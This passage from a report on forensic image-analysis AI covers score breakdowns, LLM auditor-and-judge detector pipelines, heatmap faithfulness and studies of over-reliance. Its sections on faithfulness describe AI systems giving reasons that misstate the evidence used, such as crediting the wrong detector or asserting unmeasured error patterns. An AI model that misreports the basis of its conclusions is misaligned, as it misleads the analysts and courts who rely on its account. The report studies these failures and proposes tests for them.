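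If the average were lower, the analyst would already expect the check to reduce the probability. That expectation is a reason for doubt, so the analyst should lower the probability now.

The rule also exposes inconsistent beliefs. Suppose the analyst accepts 94.1% but thinks there is a 30% chance that the phone's software caused the grain difference. Even if upholding the noise result made manipulation certain, the average could be at most 0.30 × 44.4% + 0.70 × 100% = 83.3%. An analyst with that much doubt should not accept 94.1% or report manipulation without a check. A score of 94.1% is consistent with at most a 10.6% chance that the noise result is worthless.

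### Matching modules to checks

A check helps most when it would not fail for the same reason as the module. Running the noise detector again on the same compressed copy will repeat any error the compression caused. A second neural network trained on similar pictures may also make the same mistake. These are some more independent possibilities:

| Module | Possible check | Finding that would weaken the module's result |
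|---|---|---|
| Noise detector | Obtain the original file and run the detector at its native resolution, then test other photographs from the same phone | The difference in grain disappears, or unedited photographs show it too |
| Tampering-map detector | Re-examine the marked region at full size, including edges, shadows and reflections | The patch follows foliage or another texture and not the outline of an object |
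| Compression-history check | Trace earlier copies and establish which platforms processed them | A platform recompressed the whole picture and could have hidden earlier differences |
| Metadata check | Compare the original file with upload records or a signed history of edits | Someone rewrote the fields, or a platform removed them |

Resolution matters because many traditional forensic methods are very sensitive to resizing and further compression, as Boato and colleagues note. Social media platforms commonly do both. A detector may also shrink a large photograph before analysing it, so the analyst should find out what image size the detector analysed.

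Earlier copies can provide evidence that no module has analyzed. If a copy posted before the dispute shows an empty loading bay, the analyst may be able to identify the inserted van directly. If the earliest copy found already contains the van, that is weaker evidence, because the van may have been inserted before that copy was posted. Boato and colleagues suggest combining web searches with C2PA, an open standard for recording the origin and edits of digital content. They argue that a file's history can help show whether its traces came from harmless processing.

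Obtaining the original may be the best first step even when it is slow, because it gives all four modules better material. This benefit is hard to see in a table that treats the modules one at a time, so the analyst would have to consider how all the results together might change.

### An example from DNA analysis

A DNA sample from a crime scene may contain material from several people. Most software that calculates likelihood ratios for such mixtures needs the analyst to enter the number of contributors, which can greatly affect the result. *Explainable artificial intelligence in forensics* (Veldhuis, Ariëns and colleagues, 2022) presents explanations, developed at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, for a model that predicts this number from 19 features of a DNA profile. The features are measurements from one laboratory process rather than results from separate tools, but the explanation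 works much like a breakdown by module.

The display uses Shapley values to show how far each feature raised or lowered the prediction. It also shows a counterfactual, a similar profile for which the model would have predicted a different number. Changing features at random could produce impossible profiles, such as one with 150 genetic variants in total but no more than two at any of 23 locations. The method therefore starts from a profile in the training data that has the desired prediction. It then removes any differences between that profile and the analyst's that aren't necessary for that prediction.

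The team showed DNA experts at the institute the display for two profiles, each from three people. For the first, the model correctly predicted three contributors. Six features would have had to fall, many by a large amount, for it to predict two. Four of the seven experts with usable responses noticed how much would have to change and ruled out the possibility of only two contributors.

For the second profile, the model wrongly predicted four. Lowering the total number of variants from 98 to 96 changed the prediction to three. Five of the seven experts wrote that they began to doubt the prediction, though not all of them changed their answers. One pointed out that a profile with 98 variants could easily include two false peaks. A counterfactual like this can lead the expert to go back to the profile and look for those peaks.

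The study did not test whether the display helped experts find the correct number, and two selected profiles and seven people would have been too few to test this. The experts found many of the features hard to understand, and the team advised making the features understandable before using such explanations in casework.

The same question is useful for the van photograph. If the other results stayed the same, the decision would reverse if the noise detector's likelihood ratio were below 12.5 instead of 20. Suppose the laboratory got the 20 from a test in which 60% of manipulated photographs and 3 of 100 authentic ones gave a similar result. If two more of the 100 authentic photographs had given that result, the ratio would have been 12 and the decision would have reversed. The analyst might reasonably ask for a larger test before relying on the ratio.

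### Can the explanation verify the answer?

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the system's answer. Researchers had hoped that a person given an explained recommendation would do better than either the person or the system alone. This rarely happened over a long run of experiments, and Fok and Weld were trying to explain why.

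Finding a route through a maze can take a long search, but anyone can follow a highlighted route and see whether it crosses a wall. A passage from a trusted source can likewise let a reader check the answer to a factual question. Highlighted words in a film review usually don't let a reader check whether a system has judged the review correctly. A system may wrongly call a review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, which seems a plausible reason even though the reviewer concludes that the film was terrible.

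Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the system's answer, people and the system together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when people saw just the system's answer and confidence, without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves in a review of published results. Doing better than either alone is also a demanding standard, since an explanation could reduce errors without making the pair better than the system alone.

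Most module-level explanations fall on the less favourable side of this division. The entry "+13 decibans" shows what moved the score, but the analyst cannot tell from it whether anyone pasted in the van. Fok and Weld say that such explanations may occasionally expose a fatal flaw, such as a cancer detector relying on a mark outside the lung. A tampering map that highlights a hedge would expose a similar flaw. But a bad reason does not make the answer wrong, just as an invalid route through a maze does not prove that no valid route exists. Discrediting the noise detector lowers the probability of manipulation to 44.4%, which is far from showing that the photograph is authentic.

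If this argument is right, the breakdown should help mainly by directing the analyst to evidence that can verify or refute the conclusion. A display that linked the noise result to the original file and to comparison photographs would be more useful than one that explained the 13 decibans in more detail.

### Does cheaper checking reduce over-reliance?

People may fail to check an answer because checking takes nearly as much effort as doing the task themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments that tested this idea with 731 online participants in the United States. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time.

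In the first experiment, some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted. Highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side, by an estimated 1.74 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). It made no clear difference in small mazes, and the result for medium mazes was inconclusive (95% interval −0.31 to 2.08).

The second experiment replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right". Participants over-relied more than they did with highlights, and the researchers found no difference between written directions and no explanation. In the third, the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw that version. The fourth experiment raised the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, which also reduced over-reliance.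 In the fifth, participants gave up more of a possible reward for highlights when the maze was harder, and more for highlights than for written directions.

These results support the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a route that visibly crossed a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley values don't necessarily tell people whether a prediction is true, and caution that the findings may not carry over to higher-stakes work.

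Studies with professionals have had mixed results. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave factory workers and radiologists either an AI score or the same score with a heatmap. The factory workers, who were looking for defects in electronic products and also had a picture of a faultless product, overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with the heatmap and 86.4% without it. Radiologists looking for lung lesions overruled 50.8% with the heatmap and 57.7% without it. One plausible reason for the difference is that a worker can compare the marked part with the reference picture, while a radiologist still has to judge whether a marked shadow is a lesion. The experiments did not test this, and the tasks differed in many other ways. If the reason is right, giving an image analyst comparison photographs from the same phone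 along with the tampering map could help.

The type of supporting material also affects how well people catch errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. One group had the full article, another had three relevant passages, and a third had an explanation written by a language model, which gave reasons to accept the answer but did not show the source. The explanation was the quickest to use, at 25 seconds per correct judgement, compared with 33 for passages and 46 for the full article. But the group with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, when only about 70% were right, and caught fewer of the wrong ones than either other group. The group with passages accepted 64.7%.

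Access to evidence may matter more than the form of the explanation. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 208 online participants decided whether to use an AI's fact-checking verdict or do more research. They could open two evidence documents in the same window. People who received a written explanation used wrong verdicts about as often as people who did not, but 83% of those without one opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Participants seem to have read the explanations in place of some of the evidence. A fluent summary placed before the tampering map could similarly lead an analyst to spend less time examining the map.

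Even people who do check may not check independently. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, yet over-reliance persisted. Some looked for sources that agreed with the chatbot's answer, which they had seen first. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who copy one another's habits. Making verification easier did not improve outcomes, because people still copied colleagues who used the AI without checking, but making verification visible to others did improve them. A simulation cannot establish how a forensic office behaves, but this one suggests that analysts may skip even an easy check if they never see colleagues do it.

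Fok and Weld's argument fits this later work fairly well, since source material and direct comparisons generally did more to expose errors than written justifications did. The effort of checking helps explain whether people look, but to catch errors they also need evidence that can count against the answer and a reason to take that evidence seriously.

### When to abstain or escalate

Sometimes no available check is good enough, and the analyst must decide whether to report anything definite. In *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said to Be?*, Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) use decision theory to defend "inconclusive" reports against critics who say these reports give the recipient no useful direction.

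The photograph example shows how the defence can work. Suppose an inconclusive report carries a loss of 0.5 units, perhaps because another specialist must then examine the file. Reporting "manipulated" has a lower expected loss only if the probability of manipulation is above 95%, and not reporting manipulation does only if it is below 50%. At 94.1%, abstaining is now the best choice, with a loss of 0.5 instead of the 0.588 expected from reporting "manipulated". If the loss from abstaining were only 0.2, abstaining would be best between 20% and 98%. If it were more than about 0.91, abstaining would never be best.

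Adding this option also changes which checks are worthwhile. The metadata check was worth nothing when the analyst had only two choices. It has a 30% chance of raising the probability to 97.0%, and that result would now let the analyst report manipulation instead of abstaining, so the check is worth about 0.06 units. An analyst should therefore determine which reports are possible before ranking the checks.

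Boato and colleagues want forensic systems to abstain automatically when evidence is weak or the detectors disagree. One method they recommend is conformal prediction, which uses cases with known answers to set a limit on the error rate among the cases the system decides. The limit is reliable only if new files resemble those cases, which is a serious restriction when forgery methods keep changing. They also argue that newsrooms, social media platforms and police investigations need different thresholds. Their paper reports no experiment, so it does not measure how many errors abstention would prevent or how many files it would leave undecided.

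Analysts should escalate weak evidence differently from conflicting evidence. If the modules found little because the file is of poor quality, another specialist with the same file may do no better, and the office should look for the original. If the noise detector and the compression check give strongly conflicting results on a good-quality file, a specialist may be able to identify the cause. The request should include the breakdown and a record of the checks already made, so the specialist knows which conflict to resolve.

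## Do the reasons a system gives match the evidence it used?

A breakdown of a score can lead an analyst to a useful check only if it accurately describes how the system reached that score, a property researchers call faithfulness. An analyst usually can't judge faithfulness by looking at the breakdown, because an unfaithful one has the same format and equally precise numbers as a faithful one.

One of the three ways an explanation can fail is by misreporting the evidence the system used. Suppose the display for the van photograph lists the tampering map as the main reason for the score, but the score would have been the same without the map. The analyst could spend an afternoon examining the map and learn nothing about the score.

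A detector can also fail by relying on an irrelevant feature. If most of the forgeries in its training data came from one website, it may have learned to recognise that site's compression. A faithful explanation would then point to compression traces, which the analyst might mistake for signs of editing.

A system can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose somebody did paste in the van, but the system answers "manipulated" because a face-swap detector reacted to the loading bay. An accuracy test would count that answer as correct. The explanation may even be faithful, if the detector did determine the answer, but it would lead the analyst to look for a face in a picture that has none.

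### Seven detectors, seven auditors and a judge

Li and colleagues measured wrong credit in their system, which has seven detectors, an auditor for each detector and a final judge. Two detectors detect wholly AI-generated images, two detect altered faces, and three (RADAR, NFA-ViT and TruFor) detect local edits and also return a map of the suspicious areas. Software converts every result to a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a report of manipulation.

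Li and colleagues call the description of each detector a tool card. TruFor's card, for example, lists splicing, copying within a picture and inpainting (filling in part of a picture with software). It also explains how to read the score and the map's colours. The card is the only information the language models are given about the detector.

Each auditor must discard the result if its detector is out of scope, however high the score. If the detector is in scope, the auditor checks whether the score is clearly above or below 0.5 and whether any map marks a plausible edit or just scattered texture. It then keeps or discards the result and writes a short justification.

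The judge receives the picture, the remaining results, their tool cards and the auditors' justifications. It is instructed to inspect the picture, list the conflicts between detectors and consider how likely each detector is to be wrong on this picture before deciding. If the verdict is "manipulated", the judge must name the decisive detector. The study assumes that each manipulated picture contains only one family of manipulation, so a face detector and a splicing detector cannot both be right. This simplifies scoring, but real forgeries often combine several operations.

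### Correct verdicts that credit the wrong detector

The harder of the study's two tests used 100 authentic and 100 manipulated images from datasets that none of the detectors had trained on. The manipulated images were divided equally among five types: fully generated images, altered faces, two kinds of inpainting, and splicing or copying.

Li and colleagues compared six configurations. Plain fusion has no language model. It reports manipulation if any detector scores above 0.5, and credits the family with the highest average score. In the single-agent version, one call to Gemma 4, an open model from Google, does the work of both the auditors and the judge. The unguided version has separate auditors, but its judge gets no advice about conflicts or false alarms. The other three configurations are the complete system run with Gemma 4 throughout, with OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout, and with Gemma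 4 as the auditors and OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge.

| Configuration | Authentic images cleared (of 100) | Manipulated images caught (of 100) | Caught, suitable detector credited | Caught, wrong detector credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fusion | 7 | 100 | 61 | 39 |
| Single agent, Gemma 4 | 37 | 96 | 70 | 26 |
| Unguided judge, Gemma 4 | 39 | 98 | 77 | 21 |
| Complete system, GPT-4o | 28 | 99 | 63 | 36 |
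| Complete system, Gemma 4 | 47 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| Complete system, GPT-5 judge | 82 | 86 | 72 | 14 |

The last column is the number of manipulated images caught minus the number credited to a suitable detector. This gives the number of correct verdicts that credited the wrong detector, because Li and colleagues count a missed manipulation as a failure to credit a suitable one. The GPT-5 judge caught 86 manipulated images and credited a suitable detector for 72 of them. The other 14 verdicts were correct but would have pointed an analyst to the wrong tool.

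Plain fusion did so badly on authentic images because a false alarm from any one of the seven detectors is enough to flag an image as inauthentic. If each detector raised false alarms on 32% of authentic images, and their errors were independent, only about 7% of authentic images would stay below the threshold on all seven.

Plain fusion called 193 of the 200 test images manipulated, and both the verdict and the credited detector were right in 61 of those cases (32%). With the GPT-5 judge, both were right for 72 of 104 "manipulated" verdicts (69%). Half of the test images were authentic, so both percentages would be lower in an office where forgeries are rare.

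The stronger judge, GPT-5, was much better than Gemma 4 at recognizing authentic images, but it did not credit suitable detectors more often. With 100 manipulated images, each of these rates has a margin of error of about nine points, so 72 and 74 are effectively the same. GPT-5 had fewer wrong credits partly because it flagged fewer of the manipulated images.

The standard for a suitable credit was also quite lenient. A detector counted as suitable if its tool card covered the right family, even if its map marked the wrong part of the picture. TruFor's card covers three of the five families, so a rule that always credited TruFor would have been right for 60 of the 100 manipulated images, compared with 61 for plain fusion.

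It is harder to say which part of the design helped. Li and colleagues attribute a gain of about ten points on authentic images to the auditors, but that figure compares the single agent with the complete system, which also adds the advice to the judge. Comparing the single agent with the unguided judge is a closer test of the auditors. Separate auditors raised the number of authentic images cleared only from 37 to 39, but suitable credits rose from 70 to 77. Adding the advice then raised the number cleared to 47, while suitable credits fell to 74. Auditing may therefore improve the explanation more than the verdict, although differences this small could be due to chance.

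The system also credited the wrong detector for some familiar images. The study's other test used 135 manipulated and 105 authentic images from the benchmarks that developers had used to evaluate their detectors. The GPT-5 version caught 122 of the 135 manipulated images. It credited a suitable detector for 93 of those and the wrong detector for the other 29.

Models stronger than GPT-5 now exist. Changing the judge affected accuracy more than any change to the pipeline, so a current model would probably recognize more than 82% of authentic images as authentic. The results give less reason to expect that its stated reasons would better match the evidence it used, and someone would have to measure that again.

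This measure compares the credited detector with the known manipulation, so it does not test whether the judge relied on that detector. The judge could reach its verdict from the picture alone and then name a detector that happened to agree. When the verdict is "authentic", the judge names no decisive detector, so the measure never scores the reasons for that verdict, and the analyst has only the judge's written account.

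### Two readings of the same zebras

The study's supplement includes complete records for a few pictures, which show that written reasons can be persuasive on either side. One picture is an authentic photograph of three zebras, but four of the seven detectors reported manipulation. The auditors discarded the two face detectors because the picture has no human face. The other two detectors that reported manipulation were RADAR, with the maximum score of 1.0, and TruFor, with a marginal 0.53.

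RADAR's map was bright red over the bodies of two zebras. The auditor took this as strong support for the result, because the colour followed specific objects and was not scattered like noise. The judge drew the opposite conclusion from the same map, writing that the bright areas followed the high-contrast stripes, "a known false-positive surface", and that TruFor had marked a different zebra. It correctly called the picture authentic.

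Both accounts are fluent and refer to something visible in the map, so a reader who saw only the auditor's paragraph would have little reason to doubt it. The judge's reason is better, but the record contains no measurement of how often RADAR raises false alarms on stripes. The judge's instructions include a general warning about repeating patterns, and the claim about zebras seems to extend that warning.

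An authentic photograph of a backlit cow produced a similar disagreement. RADAR again scored 1.0, its map covered the whole animal, and the auditor again found the map convincing. The judge gave three reasons for dismissing the map. First, TruFor, the only other local-edit detector the auditors had kept, did not report manipulation. Second, the judge wrote that such maps are a known false-alarm pattern on backlit objects, though the instructions' list of common causes does not include backlighting. Third, lens flare appeared in front of the cow, which would be odd if someone had pasted the cow in.

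An analyst can check the lens flare by looking at the picture, and can consider whether a forger might have added it last. To check the claim about backlit objects, the analyst would need test results that the system did not provide. A written explanation would be more useful if it separated observations like the flare from claims about a detector's usual errors, and linked each of those claims to a measured error rate.

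The auditors' standards also varied. The auditor accepted RADAR's map as a coherent object when it covered a whole cow, but rejected the map when it covered a whole face in a face-swapped picture. The rejection helped the system reach the right answer, because the two face detectors were better suited to that picture, but the written justifications don't contain a consistent rule that an analyst could apply to the van.

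### What AgentFoX and FRAME record

*AgentFoX* is designed to give its language model better grounds for trusting one detector over another. It combines four detectors of AI-generated images, which disagreed on 43.1% of the pictures sampled from seven datasets. Before any casework, the system calibrates each detector on reference pictures and stores the detector's error statistics in an expert profile. It also groups the reference pictures by similar content, noise or camera traces, and records how well each detector did on each group.

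When a new picture arrives, the system finds the groups it most resembles and retrieves their records. A language model takes these records, the detectors' scores and another model's description of the picture, and selects which detectors to rely on. This gives the system something like the measured error rate that was missing from the zebra case, but the records help only if the reference pictures resemble the one in dispute.

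The developers tested the design on pictures chosen because the detectors disagreed about them. Accuracy was 79.8% with both kinds of record, 73.8% with only the records for similar pictures, 68.4% with only the expert profiles, and 67.4% with neither. The records therefore influence the verdicts, at least on average, which is useful evidence that reports citing them are faithful. It doesn't show which records decided any particular case.

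*AgentFoX* also checks its final report. The same language model that wrote the draft compares the confidence and forensic cues in its reasoning with the stored evidence, and rewrites the reasoning if it finds a discrepancy. This could catch a score reported as 0.9 when the detector returned 0.2, but not a reason that includes the correct score yet played no part in the decision.

The developers give an example of the reports but do not measure how faithfully they reflect the evidence the system used. They acknowledge that the model sometimes gives more weight to a picture's plausible content than to subtle flaws in the pixels, and that it gives no explicit estimate of its confidence. Their results also suggest that the wording of the picture's description matters. When they replaced GPT-4o's descriptions with those of a specialised forgery-detection model, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.2%,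 even though the specialised model was more accurate than GPT-4o when each was used alone. They attribute the drop to the specialised model writing verdicts instead of the observations the system needed.

FRAME, by Zhao and colleagues, keeps a numerical record instead. Each of its 15 modules produces a map with values from 0 to 1. For each picture, the system samples 50 combinations of one to four modules, and a small neural network predicts which will work best. The system takes an equally weighted average of the maps in each of the top five combinations, then adds the five averages using weights learned in training.

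Because this last stage is only averaging and addition, anyone can calculate a module's exact share of the final map. Suppose the noise module appears in two of the five combinations, one with a weight of 0.3 and three modules, the other with a weight of 0.2 and two modules. Its total weight is

0.3/3 + 0.2/2 = 0.2

If a tool's map has a value of 0.9 at some pixel, the tool contributes 0.18 to the final map there. No language model has to describe this contribution, so there is no risk of one misreporting it.

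But the picture's overall score is the value of the brightest pixel in the final map. In the van photograph, that pixel might be in the hedge, and a breakdown of the score would then explain the hedge, not the van. An analyst should ask for the breakdown at the region in dispute. Contradiction is also hard to see, because no map value can be negative. A module contributes zero both when it has good evidence that the region is authentic and when it cannot analyse the file.

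The choice of modules has no such exact explanation. A network chooses them based on the suspected type of manipulation, the file format and simple properties such as brightness. An analyst who enters "splicing" may therefore get different modules from a colleague who enters "copy-move", and the shares in the final map would not show why. Zhao and colleagues measured how well FRAME detects and locates manipulation and how much computing it needs, but they did not test its record of each module's contribution.

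### Does a heatmap show what the detector used?

Developers trained RADAR and TruFor to mark altered pixels, so the maps from these detectors are results. Many other detectors return only a score, and software then adds a heatmap meant to show which parts of the picture influenced that score. Grad-CAM, a common method, estimates this influence from the internal signals of the detector's neural network. Such a heatmap is an explanation of the score, and it can be wrong about which parts influenced the detector.

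Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested Grad-CAM on detectors of fake faces. The test divides each picture into an 8 × 8 grid and records the importance that the Grad-CAM heatmap assigns to each of the 64 patches. It then removes one patch at a time and records how much the detector's score changes. Faithfulness is the rank correlation between the two lists. A value of 1 means that the heatmap ranks the patches in the same order as their effect on the score, and a value near zero means that there is little or no relationship between the two rankings.

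Biswas compared this measure of faithfulness with the detector's competence on fakes from 20 different generators. Competence is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen real picture, so 0.5 is guessing. Faithfulness rose almost linearly with competence (correlation 0.94). On SimSwap, a face-swapping program, the main detector's competence was about 0.95 and its heatmaps largely matched the effects of removal. On PixArt, which generates entire images, its competence was 0.43 and the heatmap's ranking was unrelated to those effects.

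The more usual test removes the most important areas cumulatively and measures how far the score falls. Biswas found that this can mislead when comparing strong and weak detectors. A strong detector often gives a fake a score so close to 1 that removing a few areas hardly changes it, which makes a good heatmap look unfaithful. An early version of the analysis ranked the detector's performance across generators in the opposite order from every other measure. Comparing ranks within each picture avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the effects.

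A heatmap is therefore a poor warning that a detector is facing an unfamiliar kind of fake. It is least informative on those fakes, where a warning would help most, but it still highlights something. Biswas suggests using the average uncertainty of the detector's scores across a batch of pictures from one source as a warning instead. For the main detector, this average identified the generators with poorly calibrated scores very well. But a disputed photograph usually arrives alone, so the analyst may have no batch to examine.

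The result covers only one heatmap method, tested on convolutional networks, which are an older type of image model. Removing a patch also makes the picture unnatural, which may itself affect the score. Even so, the correlation is strong enough that a laboratory should not assume a heatmap method that was faithful on the developer's test set will be faithful on new material.

### Accurate models with unstable explanations

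A model can be accurate and still give unreliable explanations. In *Digital Forensic AI You Can Explain*, Veksler, Akkaya and Uluagac (2026) checked the quality and stability of explanations from two leading models that identify which camera recorded a video. The models classified videos accurately, but the areas that most influenced the results did not stay in the same places and changed with what the video showed.

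A camera's sensor leaves a pattern that stays in the same position across recordings, whatever is in front of the lens. A model that relied on this pattern should not need to identify whether the video shows a street or a kitchen. Some dependence on content would be reasonable, since the pattern is easier to measure in bright, smooth areas than in dark or detailed ones. But if the areas marked as important follow people or furniture around the frame, the model may have learned something about the scenes.

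The model may be using the sensor pattern properly while an unstable explanation method misreports what it used, in which case the laboratory needs a better explanation method. Or the explanation may be accurate and the model may depend on content, which is an irrelevant feature. The laboratory would then need a better model.

A biased experiment can hide the second problem. Mostafa, Perez-Gonzalez and Masciopinto (2025) warn in *Exploring the Pitfalls of Black Boxes in Media Forensics* that deep models for camera identification often fail to address such biases and can produce misleading conclusions. For example, if each phone in a collection belonged to a different person, a model might learn to recognise the owners' homes. It would score well on other videos from the same people but fail when somebody borrowed a phone.

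### From the model to the case

If the explanation for the van photograph passes every test of faithfulness, it establishes only that the noise detector contributed 13 decibans to the system's score. To find out whether the grain on the van really differs from the grain on the wall, an analyst can measure the original file. Even if the grain does differ, the phone's own processing could have caused the difference, rather than somebody pasting in the van. A report could easily say "the noise shows that the van was pasted in" when the evidence supports only the statement about the score.

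Researchers regularly mistake an explanation of a model for evidence about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% of the papers made this mistake, for instance by concluding that a feature with a large SHAP or LIME value influences what customers do. The rate was lower in leading journals, at 16.1%.

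Wang and colleagues then tested how wrong such conclusions can be by simulating 81 datasets in which they knew exactly how each feature affected the outcome. They trained the best model they could find for each dataset and compared its explanations with the known effects. The explanations were often reasonable on average. A model had to predict well for its explanations to be trustworthy, but even when it did, some explanations gave the wrong direction or relative importance of features.

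Correlated features were the main cause in the data. When two features carry much the same information, a model can rely on either and predict equally well. Forensic modules that respond to the same trace cause the same problem. Two laboratories could train equally accurate fusion systems, one relying mostly on the noise detector and the other on the tampering map. Both systems could explain their results on the van photograph faithfully, but the main reasons given would differ.

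One practical check is to compare the explanations from several equally accurate models. Wang and colleagues found that when these explanations were similar, they were more likely to match the truth, especially about which features mattered most. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. They tested this on simulated tables, not image files, and agreement doesn't protect against a bias that all the models learned from the same training data. But strong disagreement between explanations would be a good reason not to tell a court that one module was the main evidence.

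### Tests to run before casework

A laboratory can test explanations before analysts rely on them. The laboratory needs pictures with known histories, and the most useful are those it makes itself, because it then knows where the edit is and which modules should detect it.

| Test | What the laboratory does | Result that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Withholds a module's result, or substitutes its result from another picture, and runs the system again | A module with a high rank in the explanation makes almost no difference |
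| Known edits | Makes its own forgeries and records which module gets the credit | Correct verdicts credit modules that are out of scope or mark the wrong region |
| Changed content | Records different scenes with one phone, then one scene with several phones | The explanation follows the scene and not the phone |
| Randomised detector | Replaces the detector's learned settings with random ones | The heatmap looks much the same as before |
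| Retraining | Trains several equally accurate versions of the fusion system | The versions give different main reasons for the same pictures |
| Altered record | Changes a score or tool card that a language model reads | The verdict changes but the written reasons do not, or the reasons cite the old score |

Removing modules is the most direct way to test for misreporting, as long as the laboratory also removes overlapping modules together. The changed-content test checks whether the system relies on irrelevant features, and tests with known edits show whether the explanation credits the wrong evidence. The randomised-detector test checks whether a heatmap depends on what the detector learned, since a heatmap that only traces the edges of objects can look sensible even when the detector has learned nothing. Biswas did not run this test and acknowledges that the faithfulness results are therefore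 relative to the effects of removing patches.

A laboratory can test written reasons by altering the record. For the zebra photograph, it could replace RADAR's map with one that marks an empty patch of grass. If the judge still wrote about stripes, its account would not come from the map. Running the unaltered picture several times would also help, since a language model may give different reasons for the same verdict.

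All of these tests need more than one picture. With only four modules, a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of exactly matching the order of the removal effects. The laboratory should also report results separately for each kind of manipulation and file quality, because an average over all the pictures would hide differences between these groups. Biswas's results show that explanations can be faithful on one kind of fake and nearly meaningless on another.

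The tests need repeating whenever a supplier changes a component. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the system cleared 47 authentic images before the judge was replaced and 82 afterwards, with the same detectors, tool cards and auditors. An office that had tested the Gemma version's explanations would know very little about its successor's.

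## Do explanations improve the decisions of investigators and examiners?

An explanation can describe a system's evidence faithfully and still not help the person who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers need to compare people who see a score and an explanation with people who see only the score. If the comparison group gets no advice at all, researchers can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the score.

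*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) tested whether explanations helped people guess ages from photographs. Without help, people were wrong by 10.0 years on average. Seeing a model's prediction reduced their average error to 8.4 years, about the same as the model's own error of 8.5. Adding explanations to the prediction made no significant difference. Comparing explained predictions only with unaided guesses would have shown a clear improvement, even though nearly all of it was due to the prediction.

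*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) uses a stricter baseline, in which people see both the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Module-level explanations should be compared with this baseline, because a combined score such as 0.86 already indicates a degree of confidence.

Some studies with professionals don't compare explained predictions with predictions alone. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 2018 experiment in which five anaesthesiologists looked for signs that a patient's blood oxygen would drop during surgery. They did better with explained predictions than with their own judgement alone. But nobody in the experiment saw the predictions without explanations, so the result provides no evidence that the explanations helped.

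### Three fraud analysts, tested twice

Two studies of payment fraud tested professionals and made the right comparison. Both involved the same online retailer and the same three fraud analysts. A model gives each payment a risk score, and the retailer automatically approves payments with low scores and rejects those with high ones. In the second study's data, this settled about 85% of payments. The analysts review most of the rest, so they mainly see payments for which the model's prediction is least certain.

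The explanations in both studies resembled a breakdown by module. Each listed the six features of the payment that most affected the score, with those that raised the risk in red and those that lowered it in green. The researchers produced the explanations with SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts 1,300 past payments to approve or decline. The outcome of each payment was already known, and half were fraudulent. The analysts first worked with the payment data alone, then with the data and the score, and finally with the data, the score and an explanation.

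| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

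The analysts were significantly faster with explanations than with the data alone. However, they were about as fast with just the score, so the explanations don't account for the time saved. Accuracy was 5.5 to 8.7 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but the differences were not statistically significant. Jesus and colleagues chose the number of payments to detect a difference of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain as small as these.

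More surprisingly, the score seemed to make the analysts less accurate. Their accuracy fell from 62.0% to 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the scores were unhelpful because all of these payments were close to the model's decision threshold. The artificial fraud rate may also have lowered accuracy, since analysts who expect most payments to be legitimate will miss a lot of fraud when half the payments are fraudulent.

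Amarasinghe and colleagues redesigned the experiment to resemble the analysts' normal work more closely. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% among payments sent for review and let the analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague. They also increased the sample to 500 payments in each of seven conditions. Two of those conditions used fake explanations, one listing features chosen at random and the other irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. If real explanations helped only because they made people pause, the fake ones should have helped too.

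The redesign also replaced accuracy with a measure of what mistakes cost the retailer. After talking to the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that approving a fraudulent payment costs three times its value. Declining a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8). They called the resulting measure percent dollar regret:

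regret = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments declined + 3 × value of fraudulent payments approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate payments)

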